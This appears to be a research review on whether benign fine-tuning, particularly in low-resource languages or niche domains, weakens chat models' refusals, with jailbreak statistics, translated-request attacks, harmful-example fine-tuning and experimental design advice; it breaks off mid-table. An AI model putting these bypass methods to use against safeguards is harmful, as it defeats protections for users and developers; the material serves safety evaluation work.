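# Does fine-tuning on low-resource languages or obscure domains erode safety behavior?

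## How chat models learn to refuse, and what further training can change

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer requests in conversation and decline harmful ones. Companies and researchers often train such models further, which is called fine-tuning, to teach them things like a language or technical field they handle badly. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when none of the new examples involves harm. Low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), niche technical subjects and unusual programming languages are natural candidates for fine-tuning because ordinary models handle them worst. Whether such rare material does more damage than ordinary material is a separate question that requires different evidence.

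### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages. The longest is pretraining, which gradually adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The result is a base model, which continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers so that it responds to a request instead of extending it. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to stated values, largely through example refusals and rewards for preferred answers. Instruction tuning and safety training overlap because developers often mix both kinds of example in one dataset.

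The Allen Institute for AI has published the full training process for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, next learned from about 2.15 million prompts with answers to imitate, about 260,000 prompts each with a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning. Three safety datasets supplied 110,295 of the 2.15 million prompts, or roughly 5%.

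That small share has a large effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. A first round of training on example answers with written-out reasoning lowered the rate to 8.9%, and a second round without the reasoning lowered it to 3.0%. The rate for the finished Instruct model was slightly higher, at 3.9%. Nearly all of the refusal behavior therefore came from imitating example answers, the kind of training most people also use to adapt a finished model.

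Most safety training is in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, describe existing datasets as heavily English-centric. Some models that refuse reliably in English refuse less often in other languages, even before any further fine-tuning. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that English dominates the benchmarks, the training methods and the studies of attacks. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

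### What fine-tuning does to a model

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually example answers to imitate; a hospital might use two thousand of its own discharge letters. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

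Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the original model, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i (the system prompt), uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the answer to imitate. Each term is the loss on one example, which is close to zero if the model already assigns the answer a high probability and large if it does not. No term concerns refusals, so if the change that makes the new answers more likely also makes refusals rarer, the procedure does not correct it.

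Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix. The model adds the product of each pair to the fixed weights. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, applied LoRA to two matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. Each of those matrices is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, each thin pair has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, which makes about 8.4 million trainable numbers in a model of seven billion.

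Continued pretraining is further training on large amounts of plain text without questions and answers, such as a few hundred million words of Amharic news. It resembles mid-training, a stage that some developers add before instruction tuning. According to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), mid-training still trains the model to predict text and usually uses more data than the later stages.

Benign data are training examples that neither contain nor endorse anything harmful, such as a request for a lentil soup recipe paired with the recipe. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which a model gives the help requested, so a model that helps with 30 out of 200 has a rate of 15%. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because some answers neither refuse nor help. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior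 Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, sort answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text, and count only compliance toward the rate. If training leaves a model producing only incoherent text, both rates are zero.

In their example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to give instructions for robbing a bank. After a short LoRA run on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, it began to set out a plan. When the run used school arithmetic problems instead, for the same length of training, the model still refused.

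### The result of 2023

Qi and colleagues established the effect in October 2023 on two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, training the latter through OpenAI's paid service. Most of their paper concerns deliberate attacks. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the worst possible score on 91.8% of test requests, and Llama did on 80.0%.

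They also tested fine-tuning without an attacker, using Alpaca, Dolly (about 15,000 records written by employees of the software company Databricks) and LLaVA-Instruct (80,000 examples that teach a model to discuss images). They trained the models for one pass through each dataset, with the officially recommended settings for Llama. To imitate a user who takes no precautions, they first searched Alpaca and Dolly for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. Such datasets normally contain occasional refusals, so training on the unmodified versions may have a smaller effect.

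For the test, the team collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the policy, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This is a stricter count than harmful compliance, since partial help can score lower. Each model ran with the same system prompt before and after training, but the prompts differed between datasets, so the starting values differ too.

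| Training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | not tested |

The rate rose in every case, but how much depends a good deal on the scoring method. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, when a simple keyword search replaced GPT-4 as the scorer, the rate for the Alpaca-trained Llama rose only from 0% to 5.2%, while the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.8% to 20.2%.

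The training settings matter at least as much. With a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and smaller batches, the same Llama model trained on the same Alpaca data reached 46.4% instead of 16.1%. A LoRA run reached 25.2%, so training only a small number of weights gave no protection, though that run also differed from full fine-tuning in learning rate and batch size. More passes over the data did not make things steadily worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five, which the team thought was probably because overfitting had made it worse at answering harmful requests. Since settings alone can change the results this much, comparing a rare dataset in one study with a common one in another may mislead.

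Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training (catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an earlier skill), or training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness.

Work through 2026 confirms the effect in newer models. Cao and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by at least ten points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including members of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, whereas arithmetic problems and medical exam questions mostly left them intact. The literature therefore distinguishes instruction-style data (open-ended requests with helpful answers) from task-style data (narrow exercises). All five datasets in that comparison were benign and in English,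 so harmless training sets can differ widely in their effect on refusals even when no rare language is involved.

### Three meanings of "rare"

People who worry about fine-tuning on rare data can have at least three things in mind, one of which is scarcity in pretraining. A common convention counts a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another grades languages from 0 (least text) to 5 (most). These labels are not firm, since Onuoha and colleagues point out that Swahili falls below the 0.1% line but has enough curated datasets that they and other researchers place it in the middle tier. For a programming language or a branch of engineering, a share of web pages is not a useful measure, and one has to count something else, such as files in a public code archive.

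Distance from the safety training examples is a different property. English arithmetic exercises are plentiful on the web but have little in common with a request for a phishing email and its refusal. It is tempting to assume that distant data are the more dangerous, since nothing in them resembles the situations in which the model should refuse. Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They consider a developer who keeps some safety examples in the training mix, with weight λ, and they prove that the resulting shortfall on the new task is at most

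λ Σₓ D(x) · KL(x)

where the sum runs only over inputs x that occur both in the safety data and in the new data. D(x) is the frequency of an input in the safety data, and KL(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two datasets are in the answers they pair with it. With no shared inputs the sum is empty, and the bound allows no conflict at all. On this account it is overlap that makes safety and the new skill hard to combine, and distant data should be easier to learn safely.

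The argument has limited scope because people who fine-tune on a new language often include no safety examples. The experiments accompanying the proof also used a general instruction dataset in place of safety data, and they compared training losses without measuring refusals. Still, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity between fine-tuning data and alignment data among the proposed causes of safety loss, so the distance between the two needs to be measured separately.

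The last meaning is surprise, or high loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If the probability is one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. Training raises the model's score for the correct token in proportion to one minus that token's probability, so surprising text in any language tends to change the weights more per token than text the model could already predict.

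These properties often occur together, but not always. A formulaic weather bulletin in a low-resource language is scarce in pretraining data but easy to predict after a few examples. A Hausa question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is also scarce, but its topic is close to the safety examples. English answers about door locks and medicines would produce a high loss if they were full of invented product codes, even though English is the best-represented language and the topics are close to the safety data. An experiment that swaps English for Hausa may change all three properties at once, and researchers could not tell from a rise in harmful compliance alone which of them was responsible.

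### Two questions, and two things to measure

Comparing a model before and after benign fine-tuning shows whether the training weakens safety. Testing whether a rare language or domain adds to the damage requires comparing two fine-tuned models. Suppose harmful compliance rises from 2% to 20% after training on recipes and travel advice in Amharic. If a copy trained on the same examples in English, an English control, also reaches 20%, the language added nothing, and the rise comes from the content, the format or the training settings. If the English copy reaches only 8%, the language accounts for the other 12 percentage points. Qi and colleagues made only the first comparison, so their results don't show whether rarity adds to the damage.

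Safety also has two parts, refusals and values, which a single score would blur together. Refusals concern what a model does when someone asks for harmful help. Values concern what it recommends or endorses when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as how it would use power over others or whether it approves of lying to finish a task. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) discusses the weakening of refusals by benign data alongside two other findings, that misalignment can spread well beyond a narrow training task and that behavioral traits can pass through seemingly unrelated training data. The first of these, known as emergent misalignment, can result from training on insecure program code. Either part of safety can weaken without the other. A fine-tuned model may explain how to rob a bank and, in the next conversation, describe robbery as wrong. Another may keep its stock refusals but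 give alarming answers to open questions about people, which a test made up only of harmful requests would miss.

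## Measuring refusals in a low-resource language before training

Fine-tuning can only erode refusals that a model gives in the first place. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on 12,500 toxic prompts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Llama 3-8B refused 15.6% of them. SEA-Lion, a variant of the same model for Southeast Asian languages that had no dedicated safety training, refused 9.3%. Suppose someone fine-tunes SEA-Lion on harmless Singlish recipes and the refusal rate falls to 5%. The model has lost nearly half of its refusals, but the rate has dropped by only about four points, and no training set could have lowered it by more than 9.3. In a language where the model starts at 95%, the same recipes could cause a much larger drop. Researchers therefore need to measure refusals in a language before training to know how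 training changed them.

### Translated requests in 2023

Two studies from October 2023 supply the figures that people still quote most often. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the AdvBench requests into twelve languages. ("Jailbreaking" means getting a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse.) They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand into compliance, refusal and "unclear". An answer counted as compliance if it encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one usable step toward it. It counted as unclear if it was nonsense, misunderstood the request or merely translated it.

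Their best-known result is a 79% success rate for low-resource languages. A request counted as a success if GPT-4 complied in any one of four languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani), so the figure describes an attacker who can try several. No single language came near 79%. The table gives some of the individual results. Its last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the unclear answers.

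| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |

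The 79% is a combined rate for the low-resource languages, whereas the "under 15%" that reviews often set beside it applies to each better-resourced language separately. Counted the same way as the 79%, the rate was 11% for the high-resource languages and 22% for the middle group. The gap is also large when the rates for individual languages are averaged, which gives about 35% for the four low-resource languages and about 3% for Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

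In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were interested in people who simply use a chatbot in their own language. They collected 315 harmful requests, 300 of them from a dataset published by Anthropic, and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. They followed the Common Crawl convention for low-resource languages and counted languages with more than 1% of the corpus as high-resource. GPT-4 classified the answers, translated back into English, as safe, unsafe or invalid. In a pilot, its verdicts agreed closely with human raters' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

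ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave unsafe answers 0.6% of the time in English, 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. For GPT-4, the rates were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. These results are the source of the common claim that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to meet harmful content. That comparison is with speakers of the high-resource languages, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Compared with English speakers, they would be more than ten times as likely to meet it with GPT-4 and more than twenty times as likely with ChatGPT.

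The two studies tested the same version of GPT-4, and their results are often close where their languages overlap. Yong and colleagues measured 13.3% in Bengali and 3.7% in Arabic, while Deng and colleagues measured 12.7% and 3.5%. The gap between 79% in one study and 10% in the other comes mostly from the choice of languages and the method of counting. Deng and colleagues' low-resource group was Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have far more text online than Hmong or Guarani. Yong and colleagues also counted a request as unsafe if any language in the group produced an unsafe answer. When Deng and colleagues counted this way across their three languages, GPT-4's rate rose from 10.2% to 22.9%.

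Resource labels are a poor guide to how often a model refuses in an individual language. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the Bengali requests but only 7.9% of the Swahili ones, the same rate as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. In Thai, a medium-resource language, the rate was 18.1%. A developer who knows only that a language is low-resource can expect weaker refusals on average but can't tell whether the model will comply with one request in twelve or one in four.

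### Answers that miss the point

Weak refusals are only part of the difficulty, because models also understand less in these languages. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two separately. They took harmful requests from the same source as AdvBench, translated them with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into harmful ones (H), harmless ones that recognized and declined the request (R), and irrelevant ones. With N as the total number of answers, they defined

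harmful rate = H / (H + R)

following rate = (H + R) / N

so that irrelevant answers lower the following rate and leave the harmful rate alone.

In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate averaged about 1% and its following rate nearly 100%. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu, the harmful rate averaged 30% and the following rate 74%. (The paper's introduction gives 35% and 80%, which do not match its own results by language.) GPT-4 was therefore more compliant and less competent in the low-resource languages. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answers that were harmful, about 22% in the low-resource group.

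Because the share of harmful answers is that product, a model can look less safe after it learns a language even if its safety training is intact. A test that counts only harmful answers will score a model as safe if it answers a request for a weapon with a garbled paragraph about the weather. This creates a floor effect, in which incoherence keeps the measured harm near zero whether or not the model would refuse a request that it understood. Once the model learns the language, more of its answers will make sense, and some of those will be harmful. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 28% and a following rate of 65%, so about 18% of all its answers were harmful. If further training raised the following rate to 100% and left the harmful rate at 28%, the share of harmful answers would rise by about ten percentage points with no loss of safety training.

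The effect can even reverse the apparent result of safety training. Shen and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with Meta's official chat version in five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones. The last column below shows the product of their two rates for each language, averaged across languages.

| Version and languages | Following rate | Harmful rate | Harmful share of all answers |
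|---|---|---|---|
| Base, high-resource | 33.0% | 77.4% | 25% |
| Chat, high-resource | 90.8% | 35.6% | 32% |
| Base, low-resource | 24.8% | 80.4% | 20% |
| Chat, low-resource | 36.8% | 57.0% | 21% |

In the high-resource languages, Meta's safety training more than halved the harmful rate, but harmful answers became more common overall because the base model had rarely given a relevant answer at all. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the training had made Llama 2 more dangerous.

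The direction of the changes in this table is more reliable than the harmful rates themselves. The chat version's harmful rate in English is 30% here, but Deng and colleagues found 0.6% unsafe answers from the same model, and Qi and colleagues found none using a keyword search on AdvBench. Shen and colleagues told their judge to label an answer harmful if the model "engages with the request on-topic", which could include a lecture or a safe alternative.

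Yong and colleagues' results can mislead in the same way, by making Hmong look safer than it is. GPT-4 complied with far fewer requests in Hmong than in Zulu, but when it didn't comply in Hmong, it was usually confused rather than refusing. It refused only 4.6% of the Hmong requests, and among the answers that were clear either way it complied in 86%, the highest share for any language in the study.

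Deng and colleagues noticed the problem when they tested smaller open models. In Thai, 1.6% of Llama-2-chat's answers were unsafe, 44% were invalid and 54% were safe. SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, gave 4.4% unsafe, 2% invalid and 94% safe answers. Deng and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether Llama's low unsafe rate reflects real safety or just more invalid output. SeaLLM did much worse outside the languages it was specially trained on. In Swahili, 30% of its answers were unsafe, 64% were invalid and only 5% were safe.

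A judge that cannot read the language can also produce a falsely low rate of harmful answers. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured harmful answers from Llama-2-7b-chat at 4.7% in English, 0.5% in Swahili and 0.4% in Amharic, which would make the two African languages the safest of the nine they tested. But they scored the untranslated answers with an automatic classifier that its developers had checked only in English, and they report that it was not accurate for Swahili and Amharic. Deng and colleagues translated the answers first and found that the same model gave more unsafe answers in Swahili (2.9%) than in English (0.6%). The two studies used different requests, but a reversal this large is a strong reason to distrust an unchecked judge.

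The harmful rate avoids most of this by leaving out irrelevant answers, but it can change as the model's comprehension improves. The few requests that a model understands in a language it barely knows may be the simplest ones. As harder requests enter the calculation, the rate can change even if the model treats the requests it already understood the same way as before. Scoring conventions also affect the results. Yong and colleagues counted a statement that GPT-4 did not understand the language as a refusal, while another team might count it as unclear. A baseline is most useful if it gives the shares of harmful, refusing and irrelevant answers separately, so that a later reader can calculate either rate.

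### Whether safety training reaches these languages

The comparison of the two Llama 2 versions also indicates that the gap between languages arises mostly during safety training. The harmful rates in the high- and low-resource groups differed by only three points before safety training and by 21 points afterwards. The pretrained model was about equally likely to help with harmful requests in every language it could follow, and safety training reduced that likelihood mainly in the high-resource languages.

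Shen and colleagues tried to make models safer in low-resource languages by including those languages in the safety training. They translated a public Anthropic dataset of harmful prompts and ethical answers into nine languages besides English and used it to train the base Llama 2. Training the model to imitate the ethical answers in all ten languages lowered the rate of harmful answers from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource group but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource group. Reinforcement learning did worse, with final rates of 66.0% and 78.0%. It depends on a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce better ones. In the low-resource languages, the reward model picked the better of two answers 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

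Training only on English examples halved the rate of harmful responses in English, from 86% to 43%, but did not change the average rate across low-resource languages. Training only on Kamba examples did not help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, because a model trained on too little text in a language has nothing for safety training to build on. Their direct test of this idea is weak. They repeated the multilingual training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap between the groups.

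Poor translation could explain part of the failure. All the examples in Kamba, Igbo and Hausa came from a fairly small translation model, and training on garbled refusals teaches a model little. Dunca and colleagues used a similar open model, found that its output in low- and medium-resource languages was often nonsensical, and suspected that this had weakened one of their training runs.

Lim and colleagues avoided translation by collecting Singlish posts from a Singaporean forum and from Reddit. They turned the posts into prompts and had GPT-4o write refusals for the toxic ones. Training on 25,000 examples, half of them safe, raised SEA-Lion's refusal rate on toxic Singlish prompts from 9.3% to 98.5%, and the trained model wrongly refused only 1.2% of safe prompts. Deng and colleagues used machine translation and far less data. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, and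 30% of the examples dealt with unsafe requests. The average share of unsafe answers in the nine languages other than English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%.

These successes are consistent with the pretraining explanation, because both involved languages that the model could already follow. Singlish borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil but is based on English, and ChatGPT gave invalid answers to only 3% of Deng and colleagues' non-English requests. By contrast, base Llama 2 gave irrelevant answers to about 70% of the requests in Kamba. The evidence fits the view that a model must understand a language reasonably well before it can learn to refuse requests in it. Training a model on a new language may therefore teach it to understand harmful requests without teaching it to refuse them.

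### Refusal rates in newer models

Translating a harmful request is, on its own, less effective at getting past refusals in more recent commercial models. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. For single requests, only DeepSeek complied more than 10% of the time in any language, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model complied least often in English.

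They describe this as a steep fall since 2023, citing an 83.5% rate for Swahili from Deng and colleagues. But that figure comes from an experiment that added an instruction intended to defeat refusals. Without that instruction, the 2023 rates for Swahili were 7.9% for ChatGPT and 6.4% for GPT-4, similar to those of the newer models. The Swahili results therefore show no sign of progress. In Zulu, GPT-4 complied with 53% of requests in 2023 and GPT-4o with fewer than 10%, which suggests some progress, although the two tests used different requests.

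The newer test is also small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only translations that scored well on three automatic quality measures, which left 47 requests, so one answer shifts a model's rate by about two percentage points. With all the models pooled, language clearly affected the mix of harmful, harmless and irrelevant answers (p < 0.001), but its effect on the harmful share alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). They conclude that language determines whether an answer makes sense, not whether it is harmful. That conclusion is too strong, because a sample this small could easily miss a real difference, and irrelevant answers lower the harmful share in the same languages where refusals may be weakest.

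A larger test came from government bodies in Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, together with the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The teams newly translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, and the teams used the human verdict wherever it differed from the automatic judge's.

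The share of acceptable answers in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result for both models. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as Swahili did, so the shortfall was not confined to languages with little text. But an acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and the annotators found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Part of the gap may come from useless answers rather than harmful ones, which would make the safety gap look larger than it is, the opposite of the error a floor effect produces. The teams also caution that their results rest on single runs and few annotators.

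Their annotators found answers that a simple refusal detector would misclassify. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial instructions, which a search for apologetic phrases would score as a refusal. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to decline indirectly, which the same search could miss. The automatic judge and the human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Japanese is among the world's best-resourced languages, so a judge needs checking in each language, however much text exists in it.

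The August 2026 systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a persistent gap. Its 50 studies, chosen from about 1,500 papers, mostly attribute the gap to thin coverage in pretraining. Some of its evidence is old, including the 79% figure for GPT-4, which it repeats without explaining how it was counted. Its finding that translated English tests overlook local harms is more useful for a baseline. In one case, an open model from OpenAI, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translation of AdvBench would not include a question about those products, and there are still few safety benchmarks written for African languages.

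None of the models in these tests is current, and their refusal rates do not carry over to other models, whether newer or the same age. A commercial service's refusal rate also may not describe the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum brief notes that developers do not yet know whether failures outside English come from the underlying model, from the filters that many services place around it, or from both, and recommends testing the two separately. For someone fine-tuning a downloaded open model, the relevant starting point is the refusal rate of the bare model, because a company's filters do not come with the weights.

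## Setting up a test that isolates the effect of rare data

The comparison needs three models: the original chat model, a copy fine-tuned on the rare data, and a control copy fine-tuned on ordinary data. For a new language, the control data is the same set of examples in English. Examples from an obscure technical field can't be translated into a common one, so the closest control is a set of questions and answers from a common field, of the same length and format. All three models then receive the same harmful requests, once in English and once in the new language.

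Let U, C and R be the harmful compliance rates of the untouched model, the control and the rare-data model on one of these tests. Then

effect of rarity = (R − U) − (C − U)

U cancels, which leaves R − C. The untouched model is still necessary, because R − C alone does not show whether training weakened safety. If R is 20% and C is 15%, the effect of rarity is five percentage points regardless of U. But if U was 2%, both datasets made the model less safe, and if U was 40%, both made it safer.

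The three rates have to come from the same test language. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in one language at a time. An automatic classifier then flagged unsafe answers to harmful requests. Korean is not a low-resource language, but the same arithmetic applies. Training on Korean raised the flagged rate in Korean by 11.2 points and training on English raised it by 8.0, so the Korean data added only 3.2 points. That difference is small given the uncertainty in either figure, which is three to four points each way. In English, the English-trained model's rate rose by only about 0.4 points. Testing each model only in its own training language would therefore have attributed nearly 11 points to Korean.

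Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) left this gap in the main experiments of *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used the same 1,000 examples in nine languages, but tested each model only in English and in its training language. In a smaller experiment, they also tested English-trained models in Hindi.

### Matching the two training sets

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, advise changing one variable at a time, and point out that this is harder than it sounds. For example, a larger dataset also means more training steps if the batch size and number of passes stay the same. Translating a dataset keeps the number of examples the same but changes the number of tokens. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens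 per word in Greek as in English across three model families. A Greek dataset therefore supplies more tokens per step than its English control, and a limit on example length cuts off more of its text.

A limit on answer length can also distort the test, because an answer cut off before the harmful part may look safe. A 256-token limit cut off 34% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers before fine-tuning, compared with 8% after one of the fine-tuning runs. When Nikkumbh and colleagues regenerated the cut-off answers with a higher limit, the result hardly changed.

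Who wrote the answers also matters. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Dolly and Alpaca, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers damaged safety far less. If people wrote the answers in the English control and a language model wrote those in the rare-language set, the two sets differ in authorship as well as language.

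Translation errors are harder to remove because they are usually most common in the rarest languages. Hawkins and colleagues translated their training data with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked native speakers to check a tenth of each set. The reviewers marked 17% of the Irish examples as inaccurate, and no more than 2% in any other language. Only 57% of the Irish examples and 59% of the Tagalog ones were fully accurate, compared with 72% to 87% in the other languages. A difference between the Irish model and the English control could therefore come from the language itself or from translation errors. The Hindi set was also translated differently from the others. After a reviewer found too many English words in it, the team gave the translation model detailed instructions to use everyday Hindi.

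A second control, such as a machine-translated Spanish set, helps here because the data has been translated but the language is not rare. Another check is to leave out the suspect data. After 7 of 30 sampled Korean examples failed their spot check, Nikkumbh and colleagues trained on English and Chinese alone. The flagged rate in Korean still rose from 5.2% to about 18%, as it had when the training data included Korean, so the rise did not require faulty Korean examples.

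The test requests need the same care. Hawkins and colleagues translated the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench with Google Translate, and native speakers read every one and rewrote those whose meaning had changed. They then translated the models' answers back into English for an automatic judge. In samples of 100 per language, the back-translations were at least 91% accurate in six languages but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. They expect such errors to matter little, since even a rough translation usually shows whether a model complied. That is reasonable when a model flatly refuses or gives full instructions, but less so when it gives partial help.

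### Variation between runs and test settings

Fine-tuning twice on the same data with different random seeds produces different models, because the seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. Fraser and colleagues measured how much the seed affects safety scores. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca, with 14,624 examples in each, using versions of both datasets from which Qi and colleagues had removed safety-related examples. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with the runs on self-written answers, this gave 150 fine-tuned versions.

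Each version answered the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, and at 0.7, where it picks partly at random. Fine-tuning on the original answers raised harmful compliance substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

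The test settings also added variation. The Llama models complied more often on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one model could have found the reverse. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Repeated tests of the same model at 0.7 gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. One fine-tuned Llama scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

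Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its compliance fell below the starting level. OpenAI's log recorded a safety check on each new model, and the team suspected there were other safeguards too. A test of rare data on a commercial service may therefore partly measure the company's safeguards.

The choice of test requests can also reverse a result. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic problems. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests. It is better to choose the test before training, or at least to report every test used.

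### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose a model complies with 30% of harmful requests. Another sample of similar requests would give a slightly different rate, and the standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the compliance rate and n is the number of prompts. With p = 0.3, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for 100 prompts and 2.2 for 440. The standard error of the difference between two models with the same p and n, tested on separate prompts, is √2 times as large. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times this larger standard error.

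| In percentage points, both models near 30% | 100 prompts | 440 prompts |
|---|---|---|
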